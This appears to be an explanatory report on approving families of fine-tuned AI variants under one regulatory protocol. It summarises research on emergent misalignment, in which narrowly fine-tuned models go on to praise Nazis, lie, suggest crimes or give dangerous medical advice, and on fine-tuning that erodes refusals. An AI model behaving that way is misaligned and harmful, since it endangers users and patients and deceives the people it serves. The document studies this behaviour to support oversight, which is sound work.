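# Approving families of fine-tuned and customized AI models under one protocol

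## What it means to approve a family of models

Many companies that sell AI products build them by adapting a base model, a trained model that usually comes from another developer, to a particular job. One base model can have thousands of these adapted versions, called variants, and an overseer (such as a regulator or a hospital's own safety board) who reviews each one separately will soon run out of staff. Family approval could avoid this problem. The overseer reviews a bounded set of variants once, in advance, and the developer may then release any variant in the set that passes agreed tests.

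Suppose a firm that sells software to hospitals makes forty versions of one language model, such as one that drafts discharge summaries for cardiology, another that does so for paediatrics, and another that writes radiology letters in Spanish. If a full review of one version takes an expert thirty working days, forty reviews take 1,200 days, and much of that time goes on the same facts about the base model. If a review of the whole set takes ninety days, and checking each version's test results afterwards takes two, the total falls to 170 days. On these invented figures, the single review takes less time from the fourth version onwards, and the gap widens with every update. If a change in the hospital's drug list forces the firm to retrain all forty versions, separate reviews take another 1,200 days, while the family approval takes another 80.

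The saving is worthwhile only if ninety days of review give the overseer good reason to trust versions that nobody has built yet. Establishing that trust is the hard part, and whether the review can do so depends a good deal on how the versions differ.

### How variants arise

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. The training program runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The cardiology version might be fine-tuned on a few thousand old discharge summaries. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, found that developers often fine-tune because of how a base model performs in their own domain, and that the discussion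 centres on smaller models, which need less hardware.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer resources because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. The weights of one layer form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds to W the product BA of two thin matrices, where B is d by r and A is r by k. The developer picks the rank r, which is usually small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter for that layer holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The hospital firm could keep one copy of the base model and forty adapter files, and load whichever file a ward needs.

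In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may share no weights with the teacher, so it is hard to place in any family. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, so that the model runs on cheaper machines. It involves no new training data, but it rounds nearly every weight. Some developers also merge two or more models by combining their weights, so the resulting variant has more than one parent.

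Other variants have the same weights. An agent configuration is the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards that together make up a working agent. Changing any of these, even the wording of the instructions, produces a new configuration. Giving the discharge-summary model a tool that writes directly into the prescribing system also produces one, and could easily matter more to patients than another round of training.

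### How many variants there are

Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of AI models, records which models descend from which. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to map 1.86 million models and counted 191,072 links between a parent model and a fine-tuned child. In one family, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were direct children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, so an overseer who looked only at those would have missed the other 128. Some lineages on the site run to nearly forty generations.

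These figures undercount, because Laufer and colleagues could trace only the links that uploaders had logged. They are also old for this field. On December 1, 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that, according to Hugging Face, the platform had more than 3 million public models, including over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. Constellation Research quotes an earlier Hugging Face report, according to which the number of Qwen derivatives grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026.

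The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. In August, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the number was above 300,000, while the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes had 151,448. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, apply a stricter rule. They count a model only if its entry names a parent on their list and it has more than five lifetime downloads, and they leave out copies merely repackaged to run on local machines. That rule is sensible for measuring which base models developers prefer, but an overseer would want a broader count, since a repackaged copy may also be quantized and may not behave exactly like the original.

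No overseer faces three million reviews, though. Most of these models have hardly any users. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reports from Hugging Face's summer data that 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The public count also leaves out the private variants that companies keep on their own servers, probably including the hospital firm's forty versions. The repository is better evidence of how easy it has become to make variants than of how many need approval.

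A comparison of model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, gives some idea of the paperwork an overseer could expect. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. Documentation therefore tends to be thinnest for the models furthest from the carefully documented original.

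### The four parts of an envelope approval

The envelope is the written boundary within which variants count as already approved. An approval built around an envelope needs a reference version, the envelope itself, a change protocol, and duties that continue after approval. This division is based on the predetermined change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes together with a medical device so that the maker can carry out listed changes without a new submission. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes the plan as containing planned modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria, an assessment that compares modified and unmodified versions, and plans for surveillance once the device is on the market.

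The reference version is the fully reviewed version against which the developer compares all the others. The developer has to freeze it and keep its test results, or later comparisons mean little. For the hospital family, a finished clinical version might be a better reference than the more obvious choice, the general-purpose base model, which no ward will use. Some support for this comes from Laufer and colleagues, who found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. But they measured resemblance in descriptive data such as licence, language and task, so the finding doesn't show whether the models also behave more alike.

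The boundary sets what may change and by how much. The hospital firm's boundary might allow LoRA adapters up to a certain rank, on one exact version of the base model, trained on discharge records and used for drafts that a clinician signs. It might rule out any tool that writes to a patient's record. A version outside these limits needs a new review, however well it performs.

A change protocol sets out the steps a firm must follow and the pass marks a variant must meet before release. It covers where the training data may come from, what the firm records during training, which tests it runs, and what it does after a failure. Many of the pass marks will compare the variant with the reference version. For these, the overseer needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance relative to the reference version that still counts as a pass.

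Suppose the reference version catches 95% of dangerous drug interactions in a set of test cases, and the margin is two percentage points. Because any score on a sample is an estimate, a variant needs more than a score of 93% to pass. The usual rule is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference (variant minus reference) must be above minus two points. If the variant scores 94% on 1,000 cases and the reference scores 95% on another 1,000, the lower end is about −3.0 and the variant fails. With the same scores on 5,000 cases each, the lower end is about −1.9 and it passes. Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number required, but testing forty variants on 5,000 cases each still means grading 200,000 answers for a single measure. The two days per version in the opening example are realistic only if most of the grading is automatic.

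The firm's duties after approval include keeping a register of every variant in use, monitoring how each performs on real patients, and reporting harm to the overseer. The firm must also be able to withdraw a variant quickly. The overseer needs the power to suspend the whole envelope, since a fault in the shared base model may affect all forty variants at once.

### Other things an overseer could approve

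Version-by-version approval gives the most direct evidence about each product, and it is the starting point for US medical devices. Three routes to market come up repeatedly in the record on device changes:

- 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning an earlier legally marketed device.
- De Novo classification is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate, and a device that gets through can serve as a predicate for later ones.
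- Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to the highest-risk devices and requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness with evidence on the device itself.

An overseer could approve the developer instead. The FDA tried this from 2017 to 2022 in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, with nine companies that included Apple and Roche. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the approach combined an appraisal of the company's "organizational excellence", a streamlined product review where necessary, and checks on real-world performance. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency found the approach "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. That finding concerns US law and doesn't settle whether precertified companies would have made safe products. A more general difficulty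 is that a careful company can still produce a bad variant. Under an envelope approval, the overseer can consider the company's record, but each variant still has to pass its tests.

Approving only the base model would take the least work, but it would leave a gap, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. A downstream developer, meaning a person or company that modifies or builds on someone else's model, can add capabilities or weaken safeguards, sometimes without intending to. The base model's maker is unlikely to foresee every such change, and the downstream developer may know too little about the base model to spot the risks of its own modification. Some laws try to close the gap with tests for when a modified model needs a fresh assessment. An envelope does not remove the downstream developer's need for information about the base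 model. The hospital firm can describe its adapters in detail, but it may need the base model's maker to supply facts about the original training and to give notice before altering the model.

### The case for envelopes and the case against

The plainest argument in favour is the lower cost, calculated above. Speed also matters because many changes are repairs. If the firm discovers that its paediatric version sometimes miscalculates doses by body weight, and the corrected version must wait thirty days for review, the hospital either keeps using the faulty one or does without. Under an envelope, the firm can retrain the model, run the protocol and release the correction within days, provided the correction stays inside the boundary. Requiring a full review for every change also gives developers a reason to put off small improvements, including safety improvements.

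The main argument against approving a family is that the overseer approves variants it has never examined. Suppose each released variant has a 1% chance of carrying a serious fault that the protocol missed, and that these faults are independent. The chance that at least one of forty variants has such a fault is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If full reviews cut the chance to 0.2% per variant, the chance for all forty falls to about 8%. Real faults will not be independent, because the variants share a base model and a test protocol. A family with no missed faults is therefore more likely than the calculation implies, but a kind of fault that the protocol fails to detect can also affect many variants at once. The strength of the argument depends on how much full reviews would lower the rate of missed faults. If separate reviews would mostly have repeated the same tests, the overseer loses little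 by dropping them.

The other worry is that developers have an incentive to stretch the envelope. Calling a change "inside" saves them months, so they will tend to classify borderline changes that way. They also have reason to ask for vague or generous wording at the start, and a busy overseer has some reason to agree, since a wide envelope means fewer applications later. Licences on Hugging Face suggest what happens to written conditions when nobody enforces them. Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the licence changed in about 15% of them, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to looser ones, and at times in apparent conflict with the original model's terms. A hospital supplier that could lose permission to sell forty products has more to fear than those uploaders did, but only if the overseer has a way to find out what the supplier has changed.

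## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety

Even a supplier that reports every change honestly may not know how a change affected the model's safety. The hospital firm trains its cardiology version on old discharge summaries and checks that the new summaries are better, but it has no obvious reason to check whether the model will now explain how to poison someone. Fine-tuning can change how a model answers such requests even when the training data is unrelated to them, and an envelope is sound only if all the models in it answer them alike.

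### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not told about. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" to describe how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on many unrelated subjects.

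*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that helped narrow down the cause. One model learned from the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. Another learned from the same insecure answers, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect. It seemed to matter that the answers deceived the user.

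Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained GPT-4o three times on each set of answers, varying chance elements such as the order of the examples, and tested the resulting models on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the training data. The effect also appeared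 when the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers instead of supplying examples of them.

The effect can occur in small models and after small changes. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that would reproduce it, going down to models with 0.5 billion weights and to a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

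Only some of a hospital's records would be wrong, so mixtures of good and bad data are closer to the practical case. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code answers were insecure or 25% of the health answers were wrong. Models trained on smaller shares looked safe on their test, but the test may have missed some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The team then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%.

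Training on recipes gave a similar result. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. One of the original controls also seems to cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code "for teaching" gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar teaching request, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

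This is a problem for family approval because a standard safety test may contain no prompts that resemble the training data. Those prompts are the most likely to expose the fault, and a cardiology version will receive them all day.

### Why narrow training spreads

Nothing in fine-tuning limits its effects to the subject of the training examples. A model trained on insecure code could learn to write it only for coding requests, or it could become more harmful in general, which would also make insecure code more likely. The general change seems to be easier to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found it more efficient and more stable. They tried to steer training away from it by varying how the size of the weight adjustments changed over time as a model trained on risky financial advice, but no run learned the advice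 as well as the others while staying much better behaved. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training error fell.

Wang and colleagues explain the spread in terms of characters, or personas. A model that trains on human writing learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of whom are more likely to give bad advice. Strengthening one of these characters reduces the error when fine-tuning on bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. To test this explanation, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. These interventions are stronger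 evidence than a correlation would be.

The account is probably incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Some of the change could also be forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier safety training. Forgetting cannot explain everything, because Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Forgetting may explain more of the change when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

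### Ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety too. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after training on general-purpose instructions. Both models are long out of date, and later studies have used newer models and data closer to what a hospital or law firm would supply.

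*SafeTune* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but it began to answer requests such as how to make illegal substances. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on medical, legal and financial data, with three seeds for each combination of model and domain. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested existing medical models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries about subjects such as covert poisoning and overdose. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse or, in Li and colleagues' tests, answered unsafely.

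| Source | General model | Fine-tuned for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTune* | Llama-3.2-3B | Medicine | 13.0% | 42.5% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Medicine | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Finance | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Law | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Medicine | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Law | 8.5% | 10.2% |
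| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medicine (UltraMedical) | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medicine (another version) | 1.6% | 4.8% |

The rows use different tests, so figures can be compared only within a row. The share rose in every row, by between less than one point and almost sixty. The last two rows both describe medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so an overseer who knew only that about a variant could not have predicted which result to expect. Paramkusham's results are the mildest. For the two models that initially refused most harmful requests, the average rise was 3.3 points, and legal training did almost no harm. Gemma-2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, fell more, by 10–13% after medical or financial training.

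Fine-tuned models were also less safe than the originals in other comparisons. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical versions of two Qwen3 models had lower safety scores than the originals. The score fell more for the larger model (from 6.40 to 4.85) than for the smaller one (from 5.60 to 4.50). In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. It made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original, though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

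Some studies found no loss of safety, or an improvement. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Seven of the 14 medical models they tested were safer than their general counterparts. The mean change was 3.4 points towards safety, well within what chance could produce. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and found that it became safer. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the training, so the result may be due more to the service than to fine-tuning itself.

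Most of the models in these studies are small and open, and the figures may not apply to the largest current ones. The studies above all concern safeguards weakened by accident, but Williams and colleagues point out that people can also remove them on purpose.

### Variation between seeds and tests

One test of one fine-tuned model is weak evidence about the recipe that produced it. Fraser and colleagues saved 150 fine-tuned versions of two open models, using two harmless datasets and five random seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose in every set-up, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. That nine-point gap is more than four times the two-point margin in the hospital example.

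Such a gap would not show up in the usual training records. In most of Paramkusham's set-ups, the error on held-out domain data differed by less than 0.002 between seeds. The share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse differed by up to eight percentage points, and by much more when he mixed in extra data meant to protect safety. One financial model trained with such data failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of harmful requests across three seeds.

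Results also vary between tests. UltraMedical had the worst result in the table, but in the robot study it was safer than its general counterpart, possibly because the Llama models there already violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the instructions and so had less safety to lose. The difficulty of the test matters too. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a medical version of Llama-2 refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but an automated attack succeeded against it 31% of the time.

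Scoring mistakes can also make a fine-tuned model look less safe than it is. Paramkusham first reported that legal training had led Llama 3.2 1B to answer 70.2% of harmful requests. His scoring program searched for refusals such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote a curly one, so the program missed those refusals. The corrected figure was 10.2%.

### Methods that reduce the loss

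Some repairs need little training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, but they measured this with the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of good conversation and also got a rate near zero, but the rate was about ten times higher (0.41%) when the instructions called for code formatting. Even that rate is low, and far better than with no repair.

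Other methods work on the model's internal activity. Chhabra and colleagues average that activity over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and treat the difference as the direction that represents refusal. They take this direction from the original model and write it into the fine-tuned model's weights without further training. In a simple version of the method, the automated attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4%, although one of their other attack measures rose slightly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects similar structures during fine-tuning. After training on medical questions, it preserved more refusals than ordinary LoRA did, but slightly reduced medical skill.

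The failures are just as relevant to an overseer. In *SafeTune*, a mild correction to the weights raised refusals on one test from 57.5% to 72.0%, short of the original 87.0%. The same kind of correction at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. None of the three protective methods Paramkusham tried reduced harmful answers in the models that had been safe to start with, probably partly because the "safety" data consisted mostly of helpful answers. An adapter trained on that data alone raised Gemma-2 2B's share of unrefused requests from 1.5% to 24.5%.

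### Predicting the shift from the training data

A check that could reject a dataset before anyone trained on it would save the developer and the overseer a good deal of testing. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed finding a "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as evil, and measuring how far the training examples point in that direction. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes their finding that the shift along this vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait the finished model showed. Training on maths problems with invalid solutions, which few reviewers would think to check for danger, was enough to raise the "evil" trait.

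Researchers have since tried to trace the damage to single examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with estimates of how much each example changes the weights, and reports higher accuracy. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also scores individual examples, on the grounds that as few as 100 harmless ones can severely damage safety and that filters for toxic content miss them. Format may matter as much as content. Fraser and colleagues cite a study in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation did the most harm. This may be relevant to discharge summaries, since much of their content is in lists.

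These methods are useful for screening, but they can't yet replace a test of the finished variant. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which test questions would go wrong afterward, but accounted for only 20–50% of the variation. A check after training can pick up more. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues identified became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. But an overseer often won't know which misbehaviour to look for, as these researchers did.

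### Changes that look small and are not

The hospital firm's boundary limited the rank of its adapters and the source of its data, but neither limit prevents changes in behaviour. Emergent misalignment can occur with very little adapter capacity, and a hundred training examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety, so a boundary based on size alone will admit variants that behave substantially differently from the reference version. Good results on the medical task do not replace a safety test either, because the *SafeTune* model kept its exam score while its refusals fell by almost thirty points.

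Even retraining on the same data with a new seed produces new weights and possibly a different safety score. Approval should therefore apply to the exact file that passed the tests. If a new drug list forces the firm to retrain all forty versions, the earlier safety results no longer apply, and the overseer has to decide whether testing a sample would be enough. The firm may reasonably train the model with five different seeds and release the safest result, but it should test that one again on new questions, because the best of five scores is partly luck.

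A new template for the ward's requests doesn't change the model's weights, but it can bring out behaviour that earlier tests missed. The protocol should test each variant in the format staff will use and include safety questions worded like the training data. A patch meant to restore safety also needs the full set of tests.

Changes to the scoring program also belong on the list, because a scoring error may not cancel out when the overseer compares a variant with the reference version. Paramkusham's apostrophe problem raised the original model's figure from 8.5% to 13.0% and the legal version's from 10.2% to 70.2%. If the firm changes its scoring, it needs to rescore the saved answers of both versions and have someone read a sample of them.

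## Which parameters can define the boundary

Since limits on adapter rank and data source are not enough, the hospital firm and the overseer need to consider other parameters. They could limit how the firm makes a variant, how the finished variant behaves, or where the hospital uses it. The first kind of limit is the most convenient because the firm can check it before paying for training, but it is useful only if it predicts how the variant will behave.

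*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one under the EU's AI Act. It is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. An assessor could measure the change in behaviour directly, or estimate it from "proxy metrics" such as money, compute and data. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no thresholds, which they regard as a policy choice.

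### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word): about two to run the model on the token and four to work out the corrections. If the hospital firm fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of discharge summaries, it uses about

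6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's indicative threshold for treating a modified model as new is one third of the original compute. If the boundary used that threshold, the firm could use 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations before it needed a new review. That is 500,000 times the compute of its planned fine-tune, or enough to train on about 5 trillion tokens of discharge summaries.

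An overseer can easily check compute by recalculating it from the model's size and the training logs. But even a much lower compute threshold would miss small harmful changes. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which five passes over ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. If each example had 200 tokens, the same training on the 70-billion-weight model would take 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, a thousandth of the compute for the firm's harmless fine-tune.

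Quantization can be done without training, so a limit on training compute does not apply to it. Yet *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that standard safety training can remain fragile when someone quantizes a model or adds noise to its weights. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a scan for new or increased risks. For variants as small as the hospital's, this approach would have to rely almost entirely on the scan.

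### Data and training method

A limit on data can cover the number of examples, their source and their variety. Checking it requires records of where the data came from and someone to read a sample, which is practical for a few thousand discharge summaries. But the subject of the data is a poor predictor of which of the model's answers will change.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned open models for narrow tasks and compared their answers with the original models' answers to multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. After LoRA training on 2,000 medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B changed 9.9% of its answers outside medicine, and only a third of all the changed answers were medical. Usama and Qadir also audited ten fine-tuned models that others had published. One of these, adapted for Russian, changed 14.1% of its answers to English questions.

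Similarity to the training data and a written description of the job predicted which answers outside the job's scope would change about as well as chance (0.42–0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The original model's own uncertainty was a much better predictor (0.86–0.91 for medical and legal training), because answers the model was nearly undecided about change easily. A short pilot run of the training scored 0.85–0.96 in seven of eight cases. A short pilot may therefore be more useful to an overseer than a detailed description of the dataset.

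Small details of data preparation can also matter. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir taught models to file science and technology news under "Business". The options always came in the same order, with Business as C and Science/Technology as D. The models partly learned to prefer the letter C, and 82–84% of the changed answers on other subjects moved to C. Shuffling the options reduced the share of changed answers outside the news task from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. A boundary defined only as "2,000 news articles" would have admitted both the fixed-order and the shuffled datasets.

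The training method is also easy to check from the firm's code and settings. Hacker and Holweg rank methods by how deeply they customize the model, from writing prompts, through changing settings and retrieving documents, to fine-tuning and distillation. This ranking is only a rough guide to risk. In one of their own examples, a maintenance assistant endangers workers by retrieving outdated manuals, although document retrieval ranks near the bottom.

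In fine-tuning, the settings can matter more than the method. The table shows what share of answers outside the intended job changed when Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B in different ways. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step.

| Training method | Medical questions | News rule |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.9% | 21.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 6.1% | 15.4% |
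| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 12.7% | 38.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, one seed | 5.0% | 19.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, another seed | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| LoRA with anchoring | 1.4% | 1.1% |

A rule that allowed LoRA and banned full fine-tuning would have excluded both the gentler and the harsher of these options. Anchoring, in the last row, adds a penalty during training whenever the variant's answer probabilities move away from the original's on a separate set of prompts. Those prompts need no correct answers, but they must have the same format as the prompts the model will receive in use. Anchoring kept the news rule intact, but on Qwen2.5-7B it reduced a medical gain of 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It worked less well on a Mistral model. An overseer could reasonably require anchoring but would still have to measure the result.

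### Size of the weight change

Anyone who has both sets of weights can subtract the reference version's from the variant's and calculate the length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This takes very little compute. The share of weights that changed is just as easy to calculate, but it is a weak indicator of safety, since a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

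The size of a change to a model's weights can't define the boundary, because the direction of the change matters more. Chen and colleagues added random noise to models' weights and found that test scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance from the original weights, a region they call a basin, and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. When they searched for the worst direction, the models lost all their abilities at the smallest distance tested.

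Real fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like random noise. Training on a general instruction dataset did damage sooner, and ten steps on harmful examples destroyed the model's refusals while its scores for maths, coding and general knowledge held up. A limit on length loose enough to allow useful training would also allow harmful training.

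A more selective rule would protect only the weights that matter for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a set of directions, in the weights or in the model's internal activity, that captures only safety, and found no evidence of one. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the view that safety does depend on a small set of directions, but argues that training can begin by avoiding them and later curve towards them. The papers disagree about whether there is a distinct set to protect, but on either account protecting a fixed set would not be reliable.

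### Capability scores

A capability profile lists a model's level in several broad abilities, where a higher level means the model can handle harder tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure for general-purpose models because it reflects broad changes and depends less on the choice of test questions. They suggest profiles of four abilities, based on results from tests that would also help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The hospital firm would have no such results to reuse and would have to run the tests on every variant.

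To compare two profiles, they propose the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences:

d₁(Cₒ, Cₐ) = |Cₒ,₁ − Cₐ,₁| + … + |Cₒ,ₙ − Cₐ,ₙ|

Here Cₒ is the original model's profile, Cₐ is the altered model's, and n is the number of abilities. The maximum distance, d∞, is the largest single difference. Suppose the firm updates one version twice, with these invented scores:

| Version | Reasoning | Medical knowledge | Writing | Arithmetic |
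|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| After one update | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| After two updates | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The L1 distance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for the first update and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for the second. From the reference version to the final one it is 1.1, the sum of the two steps, because reasoning rose both times and arithmetic fell both times. The maximum distances for the two updates are 0.3 and 0.4. These sum to 0.7, but the maximum distance from the reference version to the final one is 0.6, because the largest change was in reasoning the first time and in arithmetic the second.

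Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 partly for this property. The property matters less if the overseer always tests against the frozen reference version, because this measures the total change directly, whichever measure is used. If a later update reverses an earlier one, the sum of the L1 steps overstates the total, but this errs on the side of caution.

A variant can stay within an L1 limit despite a large loss in one ability. With a limit of 1.0, it could lose 0.9 in medical knowledge and still pass, so it would help to also limit the loss in any single ability. Neither distance distinguishes improvement from decline. The profile also leaves out what a model tends to do with its abilities, such as whether it agrees to explain how to poison someone. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a "propensity profile" for this but leave it to later work.

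### Instance-level answers

Two models with the same scores may get different questions right, and comparing them question by question brings this out. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who developed it to study what happens when similar models check each other's work. The formula is

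κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions:

c_obs = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

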